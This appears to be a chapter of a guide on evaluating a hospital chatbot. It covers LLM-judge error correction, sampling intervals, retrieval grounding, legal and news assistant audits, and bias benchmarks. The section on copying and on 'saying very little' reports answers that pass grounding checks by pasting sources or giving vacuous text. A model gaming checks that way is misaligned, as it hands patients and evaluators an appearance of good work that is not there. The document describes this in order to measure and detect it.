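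Suppose people label 400 random answers and find that 10% fail. The judge flags 12.5% of those 400 but only 10.5% of all 10,000 answers it graded. The labelled sample seems to have slightly more failures than usual, so the estimate should come down. The weight λ determines by how much, and the software chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If λ is 0.6, the estimate is 10% + 0.6 × (10.5% − 12.5%), or 8.8%. With a judge as good as the one in the example, this is about as precise as labelling 700 answers by hand without a judge.

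A poor judge distorts the estimate less with PPI++ than with the Rogan–Gladen formula, because λ approaches zero as *J* does, leaving an estimate based on the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods and, according to Fiedler, found PPI++ more precise for pass-or-fail grades.

Fiedler also tested both methods on a comparison of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions whose answers were known. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points of accuracy, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

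| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the judge's raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen, and the correction with shared error rates made the mistake much worse. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not fit both. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval missed the true value. In mathematics, the two values of *J* were not clearly different, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the two models were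 practically tied.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it stays unbiased when the labelled answers and the test answers fail at different rates, whereas prediction-powered inference can be biased. But the formula stays unbiased only if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets, and they weren't in Fiedler's biology test. A hospital that can label a random sample of its current chatbot's answers should use PPI++. Reusing old labels with Rogan–Gladen reduces the labelling needed, but checking whether the error rates still hold requires some new labels anyway.

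### What judges favour

Both methods estimate an average error rate, but judges make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than others. Li and colleagues describe studies in which judges rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors, mistook clear organisation for completeness, and took an assertive tone for professional credibility. Judges may also favour longer answers, the first answer in a pair, and answers from related models.

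A judge from the same family as the chatbot's model may also miss the chatbot's errors, even if it doesn't favor the family's style. The two models probably learned from similar text, so the judge may have the same gap in knowledge that caused the error. Suppose two chatbots both fail on 10% of questions, and the judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both. If its sensitivity is 0.80 for one chatbot but 0.60 for the one from its own family, it flags 12.5% of the first chatbot's answers and 10.5% of the second's, so the second looks two percentage points better even though both fail equally often.

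The hospital can reduce these biases by hiding which model wrote each answer, using judges from several model families, and showing pairs in both orders. It can test for length bias by adding two true, harmless sentences to each of 100 answers and grading them again. If the judge then rates the answers as better supported, it is responding to length.

An audit by a second model can be useful, but it needs to check both the answers the judge rejected and the ones it accepted. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of simple tasks, used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and Claude Fable 5.2 to check the judge's rejections. Claude flagged only about 3% of the rejected answers as potentially correct or defensible, which is good evidence that the judge wasn't too harsh. But the audit didn't cover accepted answers, so it can't show how often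 the judge accepted wrong ones.

An LLM judge needs a separate check on expert tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears disputes over public contracts. All three did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the part that required a written judgment. The LLM judge's marks often differed from those of the official examiners. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the best current judges, but it suggests that a model's score on a knowledge test is a poor reason to trust it to grade professional writing.

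### What a judge needs to see

A better judge cannot make up for missing evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had already labelled, once with the source document and once without. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where chance is 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge did far worse without the source than the cheapest did with the source, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

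These scores correspond to a *J* of 0.13 to 0.17 without the source and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. A one-point error in the flagged share would therefore change the corrected rate by six to eight points without the source, but by less than two points with it.

In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that its passages did not give enough information. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

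Adding a reference answer can make the judge worse. On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with the article alone to 0.618 when it also had a correct summary written by a person. It wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%, probably because two good summaries can select different facts and the judge treated anything missing from the reference as an error. On questions with a single right answer, the reference helped. The hospital should therefore give its judge the articles when checking whether an explanation is supported, and save the anaesthetists' reference answers for questions such as "How many hours before surgery must I stop eating?"

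The judge may not need the whole source. When Kumar and colleagues supplied only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many human-marked errors as it did with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. This result is less certain than the one on labelled claims, because a second model decided whether each error the judge reported matched a human-marked one. In a related test, providing the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under this lenient matching, but made no clear difference under a strict rule based on quoted text.

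Feedback from a judge without the relevant material can also make answers worse. In an experiment on following instructions, models met 84% of the requirements at first. They met 70% after revising with comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87% when they were told to revise but given no comments.

### How much the questions matter

Even a perfect grader leaves sampling error, because another set of questions would have produced a different number of failures. In the hospital's 400-question test, the 95% intervals are about 2.3% to 6.9% for the ordinary questions (12 failures in 300), 13% to 29% for the risky ones (20 in 100), and 2.1% to 6.5% for the overall rate of 4.3%. The test is too small to establish that the chatbot meets the target of at most 5% failures, although its measured rate was below that. If the failure rate stayed the same, the hospital would need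 about 3,000 ordinary questions to bring the upper end of the overall interval below 5%.

Claims from the same answer are not independent, because one failed search can make several of them wrong. Suppose 400 answers contain five claims each, and 8% of the 2,000 claims fail. Treating the claims as independent gives an interval of ± 1.2 points. If the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. The interval widens to ± 1.8 points, about what 900 independent claims would give.

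Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups, and the same method works for claims that come from the same answer. Another method is the bootstrap, in which software draws 400 whole answers at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the failure rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Kumar and colleagues resample whole answers because claims in the same answer are related. For HalluHard, the software would resample whole conversations.

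Comparisons between two versions of a chatbot are more precise when both answer the same questions. Suppose the old version fails on 40 of 400 questions and the new one on 28. If the versions were equally good and each answered different questions, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Now suppose they answered the same questions and both failed on 20 of them. Then the old version alone failed on 20 questions and the new one alone on 8. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

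Rerunning the same questions adds less information than asking new ones. Suppose 10 of 100 questions fail on every run and the other 90 never do. Six runs produce 60 failures in 600 answers, and treating those answers as independent gives an interval of 7.8% to 12.7%. The hospital has still tested only 100 questions, so the correct interval is 5.5% to 17.4%. Repeated runs are useful mainly for finding questions that the chatbot fails only some of the time.

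A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* independent successes is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives a limit of approximately 3/*n*. After 300 questions with no failures, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, the hospital would need about 3,000 such questions. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the limit after 300 clean results rises to 1.25%.

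Published intervals may differ slightly from the 3/*n* rule. Kelly and colleagues give a lower limit of 97.3% for a perfect score on 136 groups of questions, which allows up to 2.7% failures, whereas the rule gives 3/136, or 2.2%. The figures differ because Kelly and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail, while the rule puts all 5% in one tail.

### Right on average and right every time

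Karp and colleagues point out that the law requires answers to be "always correct", not just "correct on average". *Humanity's First Exam* measures the difference on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. It has 136 families of four closely related prompts, and each model answers every prompt six times.

If a model gets a prompt right in five of six runs, its average accuracy on that prompt is 83%. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct. There are 15 ways to choose four runs, and only 5 exclude the incorrect run, so the chance is 33%. They multiply these chances for the four prompts in a family to get the chance that all 16 answers are right, then average over the families.

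The table compares this figure with what each model would score if its errors were spread independently over all the attempts:

| Model | Right on a single attempt | All 16 right, if errors were independent (≈) | All 16 right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
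| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |

Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single attempt but by 29 points when all 16 answers must be right. The models still get all 16 right much more often than they would if their errors were independent, because each model's failures are concentrated on certain prompts. Across the 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from prompts it got right in only some runs.

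Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had caused at least one error in an earlier group of models, so the scores don't estimate how often these models fail on simple questions in general. Visual mistakes account for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less relevant to a text-only chatbot. Refusals count as failures. Without them, Opus 5.5 would score 67.4%. People got 90.8% of the original prompts right, but each person answered a prompt only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 16-answer scores.

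The average is the right figure for estimating how many patients will get a bad answer. With 200 questions a week and a 4.3% failure rate, the hospital should expect eight or nine bad answers a week, and a week without any would be extremely unlikely. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, about one week in five would include at least one.

The hospital can use the consistency figure to decide how to handle failures. If the chatbot gets a question wrong in all six runs, staff can look for a lasting cause, such as a missing article or a search that returns the wrong passage. If it gets the question wrong in only one, the articles and the search may be fine, and a single test would usually miss the problem.

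## Tying answers to a set of documents and finding where that fails

The same wrong answer can come from a missing article, a poor search, or a model that doesn't use what the search found, and fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. The hospital therefore needs to know which of them each grounding method can fix, and to measure the search and the model separately.

### Splitting, indexing and searching the articles

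Suppose an article tells patients to take their usual tablets on the morning of surgery and adds, two paragraphs later, "This does not apply to blood thinners." If the software splits the article between the advice and the exception, the search may return only the advice. The chatbot will then give a dangerous answer that the retrieved passages fully support. Longer passages reduce this risk, but a single embedding has to represent several topics and matches a narrow question less well. One compromise is to search short passages and give the model the whole section around each match.

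The software stores the embeddings in a vector database, an index for finding similar lists of numbers quickly. It should also store each article's date and status there, because the embeddings of an old leaflet and its replacement will be very similar and won't show which one applies.

Some questions need more than one search. For example, answering "I take insulin and my operation is at 2 p.m. When should I stop eating?" requires both the diabetes article and the fasting article, but a single search may return ten passages about insulin and none about fasting. Kenthapadi and colleagues describe methods that break such a question into several queries, and others that train the search to favour passages that lead to better answers.

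Retrieval is easy to keep current, since a changed article only needs re-indexing. The main running cost is the longer prompt. Passages in the NICE system averaged about 280 words, so ten of them add roughly 2,800 words to a one-line question. Adding more text soon stops helping. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, raised the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens (word fragments) and found that somewhat more questions became answerable. Raising it further to 10,000 made practically no difference.

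### Getting the model to use what the search finds

Fine-tuning can help when a model ignores its passages. This is further training on a fairly small set of examples, each with a question, some passages and a good answer. Kenthapadi and colleagues recommend varying how much irrelevant text the passages contain, so that the model learns to ignore it. Some developers also add passages that contradict what the model learned in earlier training. For example, the hospital could change "two hours" to "three hours" in a copy of its fasting article and train the model to answer "three hours". Somebody has to write and check these examples, and the hospital has to repeat the training when it moves to a new model.

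*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without human-written answers by having it play three roles. The Solver answers from the documents. The Proposer turns that answer into small question-and-answer pairs, such as "How many hours before surgery must I stop drinking? Two." The Checker answers the same questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's text, because a checker that sees a draft tends to confirm it. The reward is 0 if all the Checker's answers match those in the pairs and −1 if any differ. *MARCH* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with leading closed models on hallucination tests after this training.

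The reward measures agreement, though, so it doesn't penalize the model for misreading a table the same way in both roles. An answer with no checkable claims can't produce a mismatch either. The training also concentrates on numbers, so it may be less effective at reducing mistakes about words like "unless".

Other methods intervene while the model answers, without changing the model itself. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a grounding checker picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 15 always fail because the passage needed to answer them is missing, and 10 fail half the time. A single answer per question gives 20 failures on average. With four answers and a perfect checker, each of the 10 unstable questions fails only if all four answers do, which happens one time in sixteen, so the average falls to 15.6. Generating and checking four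 answers per question therefore removes about four failures, and no larger N can bring the total below 15. A real checker also makes mistakes, and picking the highest score favours answers whose errors it misses.

Context-aware decoding works on each word. The software calculates the model's probabilities for the next word twice, with the passages in the prompt and without them, and boosts the words that the passages made more likely:

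new weight = *p*(with passages) × [*p*(with passages) / *p*(without passages)]ᵅ

Suppose the hospital is stricter than most and its article allows water only until three hours before surgery. With the article in the prompt, the model gives "three" a probability of 45% and "two" 55%. Without it, the figures are 10% and 90%. At α = 1, the new weights are 0.45 × 4.5 = 2.03 for "three" and 0.55 × 0.61 = 0.34 for "two", so the probability of "three" rises to 86%. The method needs a second run of the model for every word and access to the model's probabilities, which sellers of commercial models often withhold. It also increases a passage's influence just as much when the passage is wrong. Kenthapadi and colleagues warn that increasing groundedness in these ways can make answers less fluent or helpful.

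In revision, a checker marks the unsupported claims in a draft, the model rewrites them, and the checker reads the result. The patient has to wait for at least one more answer and one more check. If the passages don't contain the right fact, the model can only delete or soften the claim.

The hospital could also continue a model's pretraining on its own articles, which Kenthapadi and colleagues call corpus tuning. This helps with specialised vocabulary, such as drug names that were rare in the original training text. But it is a poor way to teach the fasting rule, because the model keeps no reliable record of which article a fact came from, and the hospital would have to retrain it whenever the rule changed.

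### Measuring the search and the model separately

Kenthapadi and colleagues list three measurements for a retrieval system, each of which compares two texts. Context relevance is whether the passages bear on the question, faithfulness is whether the passages support the answer, and answer relevance is whether the answer addresses the question. Here is how they separate the faults when a patient asks, "Can I drink water on the morning of my operation?" and the fasting article allows it until two hours before:

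| Passages found | Answer | Context relevant | Faithful | Answer relevant | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting | "No, nothing after midnight." | yes | no | yes | the model |
| Fasting | "Fasting rules help keep you safe." | yes | yes | no | the model, which evaded the question |
| Visiting hours | "Visitors can come from 2 p.m." | no | yes | no | the search |
| Visiting hours | "Yes, until two hours before." | no | no | yes | the search, and a model that should have declined |

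The last answer is true, so a test of accuracy alone would not reveal that the search had failed.

A relevant passage may still lack the answer. An article on fasting before a blood test is close to the subject but no help to a surgical patient. The hospital therefore also checks whether the passages contain enough to answer each question. Suppose they do for 80 questions out of 100:

| | Right, from the passages | Wrong or unsupported | Declined | Total |
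|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the answer | 68 | 9 | 3 | 80 |
| Passages lack the answer | 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 21 | 11 | 100 |

The chatbot answers 89 questions, and 21 of those answers (24%) are wrong or unsupported. The rows, unlike that percentage, show what to repair. The search fails on 20% of the questions. The model mishandles 12 of the 80 questions it could have answered (15%), and it answers 60% of the time when it should decline.

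The best repair depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. This table shows what would happen if the hospital fixed one fault completely, with net scores for three penalties per wrong answer:

| Repair | Right | Wrong | Net score, penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 21 | 47 | 5 | −121 |
| Search always finds the answer | 85 | 11.25 | 74 | 51 | −16 |
| Model always uses the passages correctly | 80 | 12 | 68 | 44 | −28 |
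| Model always declines when it should | 68 | 9 | 59 | 41 | −13 |

Improving the search gives the higher score at the two lower penalties. At the highest penalty, improving when the model declines to answer gives the higher score, although it adds no right answers. The search figures assume that the model would handle the newly found passages as well as the others, which may be optimistic because the questions where the search fails are probably harder.

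### When the passages don't contain the answer

Joren and colleagues define context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can use it on live questions. Context can also be sufficient when its passages are wrong. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering "Which country does Ali live in?" because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

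To test automatic raters, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of question and context by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched 93% of the labels. An entailment model matched only 83%, even though it had the correct answer to look for. They also compared models' answers on these hand-labelled questions, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not:

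| Model | Sufficient: right | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

Claude would have looked like the safest model if the test had included only answerable questions, but when the passages lacked the information needed to answer, it was wrong more than twice as often as GPT-4o. This difference is a good reason to include unanswerable questions in the test. The table is no guide to which current model to buy, because these models date from 2024 and 52 questions give only rough figures (Gemini's 40% could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%).

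Retrieval can make a model less likely to decline to answer. With documents, the share of questions that Claude declined fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini's fell from 100% to 19%. Much of that fall is intended, because retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context may also raise a model's confidence, which would explain some of the wrong answers.

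Withholding every answer whose passages are insufficient would also discard correct answers. On larger question sets, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some were yes-or-no questions that a guess would often get right. In others, the passages supplied one piece of information the model lacked, and the rest came from its training. Discarding these answers would be a serious loss for a general assistant but a smaller one for the hospital, because it can't trace them to an article and would count them as ungrounded anyway.

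Joren and colleagues instead used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those most likely to be. When Gemini answered about 70% of the questions in one set, its accuracy was more than 5 points higher with both signals than with confidence alone. For Gemma on another set, adding the label did not improve accuracy. Measuring confidence can take a lot of computation, since for open models it required 20 sampled answers to each question plus repeated self-checks.

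Training a model to decline proved harder. Kenthapadi and colleagues recommend including examples whose correct answer is "I don't know". Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B, a small open model, using 2,000 examples. In 400 of them, the context was insufficient and the answer was "I don't know". These are the results on Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

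| Version of the model, all with retrieval | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| Fine-tuned with "I don't know" examples | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

After fine-tuning on ordinary answers, the model completely stopped declining to answer questions, and the special examples restored only a little of that behaviour. The training was unstable and the model was small, so the approach may still work for larger models. But the result shows that a hospital can't assume such training worked without measuring it.

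### When the passages conflict

Contradictory passages also count as insufficient, unless something in them shows which one applies. Kenthapadi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond to them. A simple policy may be enough for the hospital. The newer approved article takes priority, and if neither has priority, the chatbot reports the disagreement and refers the patient to a nurse. Staff can test this by putting an old and a new leaflet in the prompt, then swapping their order. If the answer changes with the order, the model isn't following the dates.

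A conflict between the passages and the model's memory is harder to detect, because the two usually agree. To create one deliberately, the hospital could take 50 questions that the model answers correctly without documents, change the relevant fact in a copy of each article, and ask again. If the model follows the altered article 38 times, gives the original fact 9 times and declines to answer 3 times, it has overridden the article in 18% of cases. An ordinary test would score those 9 answers as correct, because the unaltered articles contain the same facts.

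A model that got from 38 to 50 by following every passage would also repeat a misprinted dose. So the hospital might want the model to stay with the article but tell staff when the article conflicts with what the model learned in training, so that a person can check the article.

### Copying the passages or saying very little

Copying is the safest way to score well on faithfulness. Kenthapadi and colleagues cite a study that found several commercial AI search engines quoting their sources verbatim. A patient who asks about insulin and receives four pasted paragraphs has a faithful answer but still has to find the relevant line. The hospital could measure copying by counting how many of an answer's words fall in runs of ten or more that also appear in the passages. Some copying is desirable, because the exact wording of a dose is safer than a paraphrase, but long quotations can raise copyright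 questions.

A model can also pass a check for grounding by saying very little. To guard against this, the grounding part of FACTS separately checks whether the answer meets the user's request (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). An answer gets credit only if LLM judges decide that it meets the request and that the document supports every claim that needs support. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports that sentence, but the answer fails because it gives no reasons.

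In the first version of the test, this check lowered models' scores by 1 to 5 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9 and lost first place to an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6 to 83.6.

The check catches only blatant cases, because all three judges had to reject an answer to disqualify it. The judges were also weak at the task, matching the human labels on 67% to 70% of 450 answers. Their error rates imply that two-thirds of the answers had the same label, so giving every answer that label would have scored 67%. A list of required facts for each question would leave the judge less to decide.

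The grounding judges also make mistakes. For the current version, Cheng and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 after testing candidates on 320 answers with human labels. Their figures imply that Gemini passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded answers and rejected 42 of the 252 grounded ones, while GPT-5 passed 22 and rejected 69. Youden's *J* is therefore about 0.32 for Gemini and 0.40 for GPT-5. Scores from such judges can still rank models that differ widely, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2 in December 2025 does not mean that documents supported 74.2% of its answers.

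### Legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research assistant, Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested it along with two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, all of which retrieve documents before answering. Of the 202 questions, 80 were on general legal research, 70 were on matters that vary by place or have changed over time, 30 were on simple facts about cases, and 22 had a false premise. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they couldn't choose them based on the results. They graded the answers by hand, and another grader who hadn't seen their labels agreed with them on 85% of a sample (a kappa of 0.77).

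They counted an answer as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Their standard for grounding is stricter than Kenthapadi and colleagues' because the source must also be good law, so an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case fails.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers (≈) |
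|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Practical Law kept its rate down by giving incomplete answers to most of the questions. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But Westlaw and Practical Law answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy.

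Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for errors. If errors were spread evenly through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its error rate from 17% to about 26%. Length could therefore explain around half of the gap in error rates between the two tools.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for causes by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. An answer could have several:

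| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, or was no longer law | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis would gain most from better search, and Westlaw from a model that interprets documents more accurately. Westlaw stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in a ruling on fraudulent loans. Lexis, asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, offered a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation would pass HalluHard's first check, but it was "hallucination-free" only in that sense. The causes of these errors are partly guesswork because the tools list the documents they retrieved but not the exact text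 that reached the model.

The test refutes the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucination. It doesn't measure how often lawyers encounter hallucinations, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. They also tested the products in spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards, so these percentages are not a sound basis for choosing between the tools today.

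### News answers

News is harder to ground because facts and sources keep changing. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. Each prompt asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the assistant added opinion, and whether it kept opinion separate from fact.

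They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This is often a sourcing problem, such as a link that doesn't support the claim or no link at all. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and significant inaccuracies 20%, so it would be a mistake to read the 45% as the share of false answers. The average also hides a large difference between products:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
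|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. One of Gemini's answers also shows that a real source can be unsuitable. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France programme, presented its jokes as reporting, and linked to a British newspaper's video instead of the programme.

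Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study.

The journalists judged how assistants treated their own employers' work, and the study has no human-written answers for comparison. Asking assistants to use one broadcaster's material also makes sourcing harder than it would be for an ordinary question. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the earlier study to 37%. The EBU treats this as an improvement, but the comparison is inexact because the second round switched to free versions.

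Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the 2025 figures. It also cited a survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year earlier.

A different kind of test, run in August 2026 by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave a more favourable result. It used queries based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Rejecting a known falsehood is a narrower task than giving a well-sourced account of a changing story, so the sourcing problems the EBU found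 may well persist. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, which a claim-by-claim check would miss.

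## Measuring bias

An approved article can settle whether a dose is right, but it can't settle whether a chatbot treats people fairly. The evaluator first has to decide what counts as bias. The word covers several problems, and a model can do well on one and badly on another:

| Problem | How it might look at the hospital | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped content | Every surgeon in the chatbot's examples is a man and every nurse a woman | How often the text links a group with a trait |
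| Unequal quality of service | Patients with Arabic names get vaguer answers | Accuracy and completeness for each group |
| Unequal decisions | The model recommends fewer urgent calls for older patients with the same symptoms | Decisions on matching cases |
| Political slant | A patient who asks about abortion law gets a better case for one side | Replies to requests from opposing sides |

Most tests of the first three problems treat any difference between groups as a fault. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that in 32 of them the ideal was to treat all groups identically.

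### When equal treatment is the wrong target

A bias test that demands identical replies for every group can penalize a model for making justified distinctions. Before an operation, hospital staff ask women of childbearing age, but not men, whether they might be pregnant. A chatbot that did the same would fail such a test. Wang and colleagues give the example of an American shop that bans headwear. The shop can stop an employee from wearing a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

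They separate questions of fact from questions of value. Which religious groups could argue for asylum is mostly factual. Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party depends on values, which the evaluator has to state and other people may reject. More than half of the benchmarks they reviewed tested neither kind of question. For example, a test that asks a model to complete "The woman worked as" doesn't specify whether the answers should match today's workforce or an equal one.

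Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half of the questions call for a distinction between groups and half do not. Two scores summarise the answers:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + uncalled-for distinctions)

A model that draws the right distinction on 600 of the first 1,000 questions, and draws a distinction on 200 of the other 1,000, scores 600/1,000 = 0.60 on one measure and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 on the other. Guessing would score about 0.33 on both.

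GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on tests of difference awareness and contextual awareness. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but changed its answer to "neither" when the prompt told it to be fair. Prompts that encouraged distinctions between groups also led the models to draw more of them where none was warranted.

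The models date from 2024, and half of the question sets rest explicitly on American law or circumstances. An October 2026 reply, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, also disputes this interpretation. It suggests that models can recognise the relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they have to spot a difference and judge its importance in one step. Separating the two steps significantly improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. The hospital could try the same thing with little effort, by having its chatbot first decide whether a patient's sex or age matters to the question and then write the answer.

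### Questions with a missing fact

*BBQ* (2021), short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether a model fills a gap in a story with a stereotype. It has 58,492 questions, each with three possible answers: one that fits the stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) gives this example:

- **Ambiguous:** A board meeting started late because a man and a woman were late. Who was the secretary? The right answer is "unknown".
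- **Clarified:** The story adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking the notes. The right answer is now "the man".

The clarified version is needed because a model that always answered "unknown" would otherwise look perfectly fair. Each story also comes with a second question that reverses the first, such as who was in charge. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version of the test, explains that a model that picks the same group for both questions has a habit of choosing certain words rather than a stereotype.

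The evaluator reports accuracy on both versions, along with a bias score that runs from −100 to 100. Suppose a model answers 200 ambiguous questions and says "unknown" to 180 of them. Of its other 20 answers, 15 fit the stereotype and 5 go against it. The calculation is:

lean = 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5

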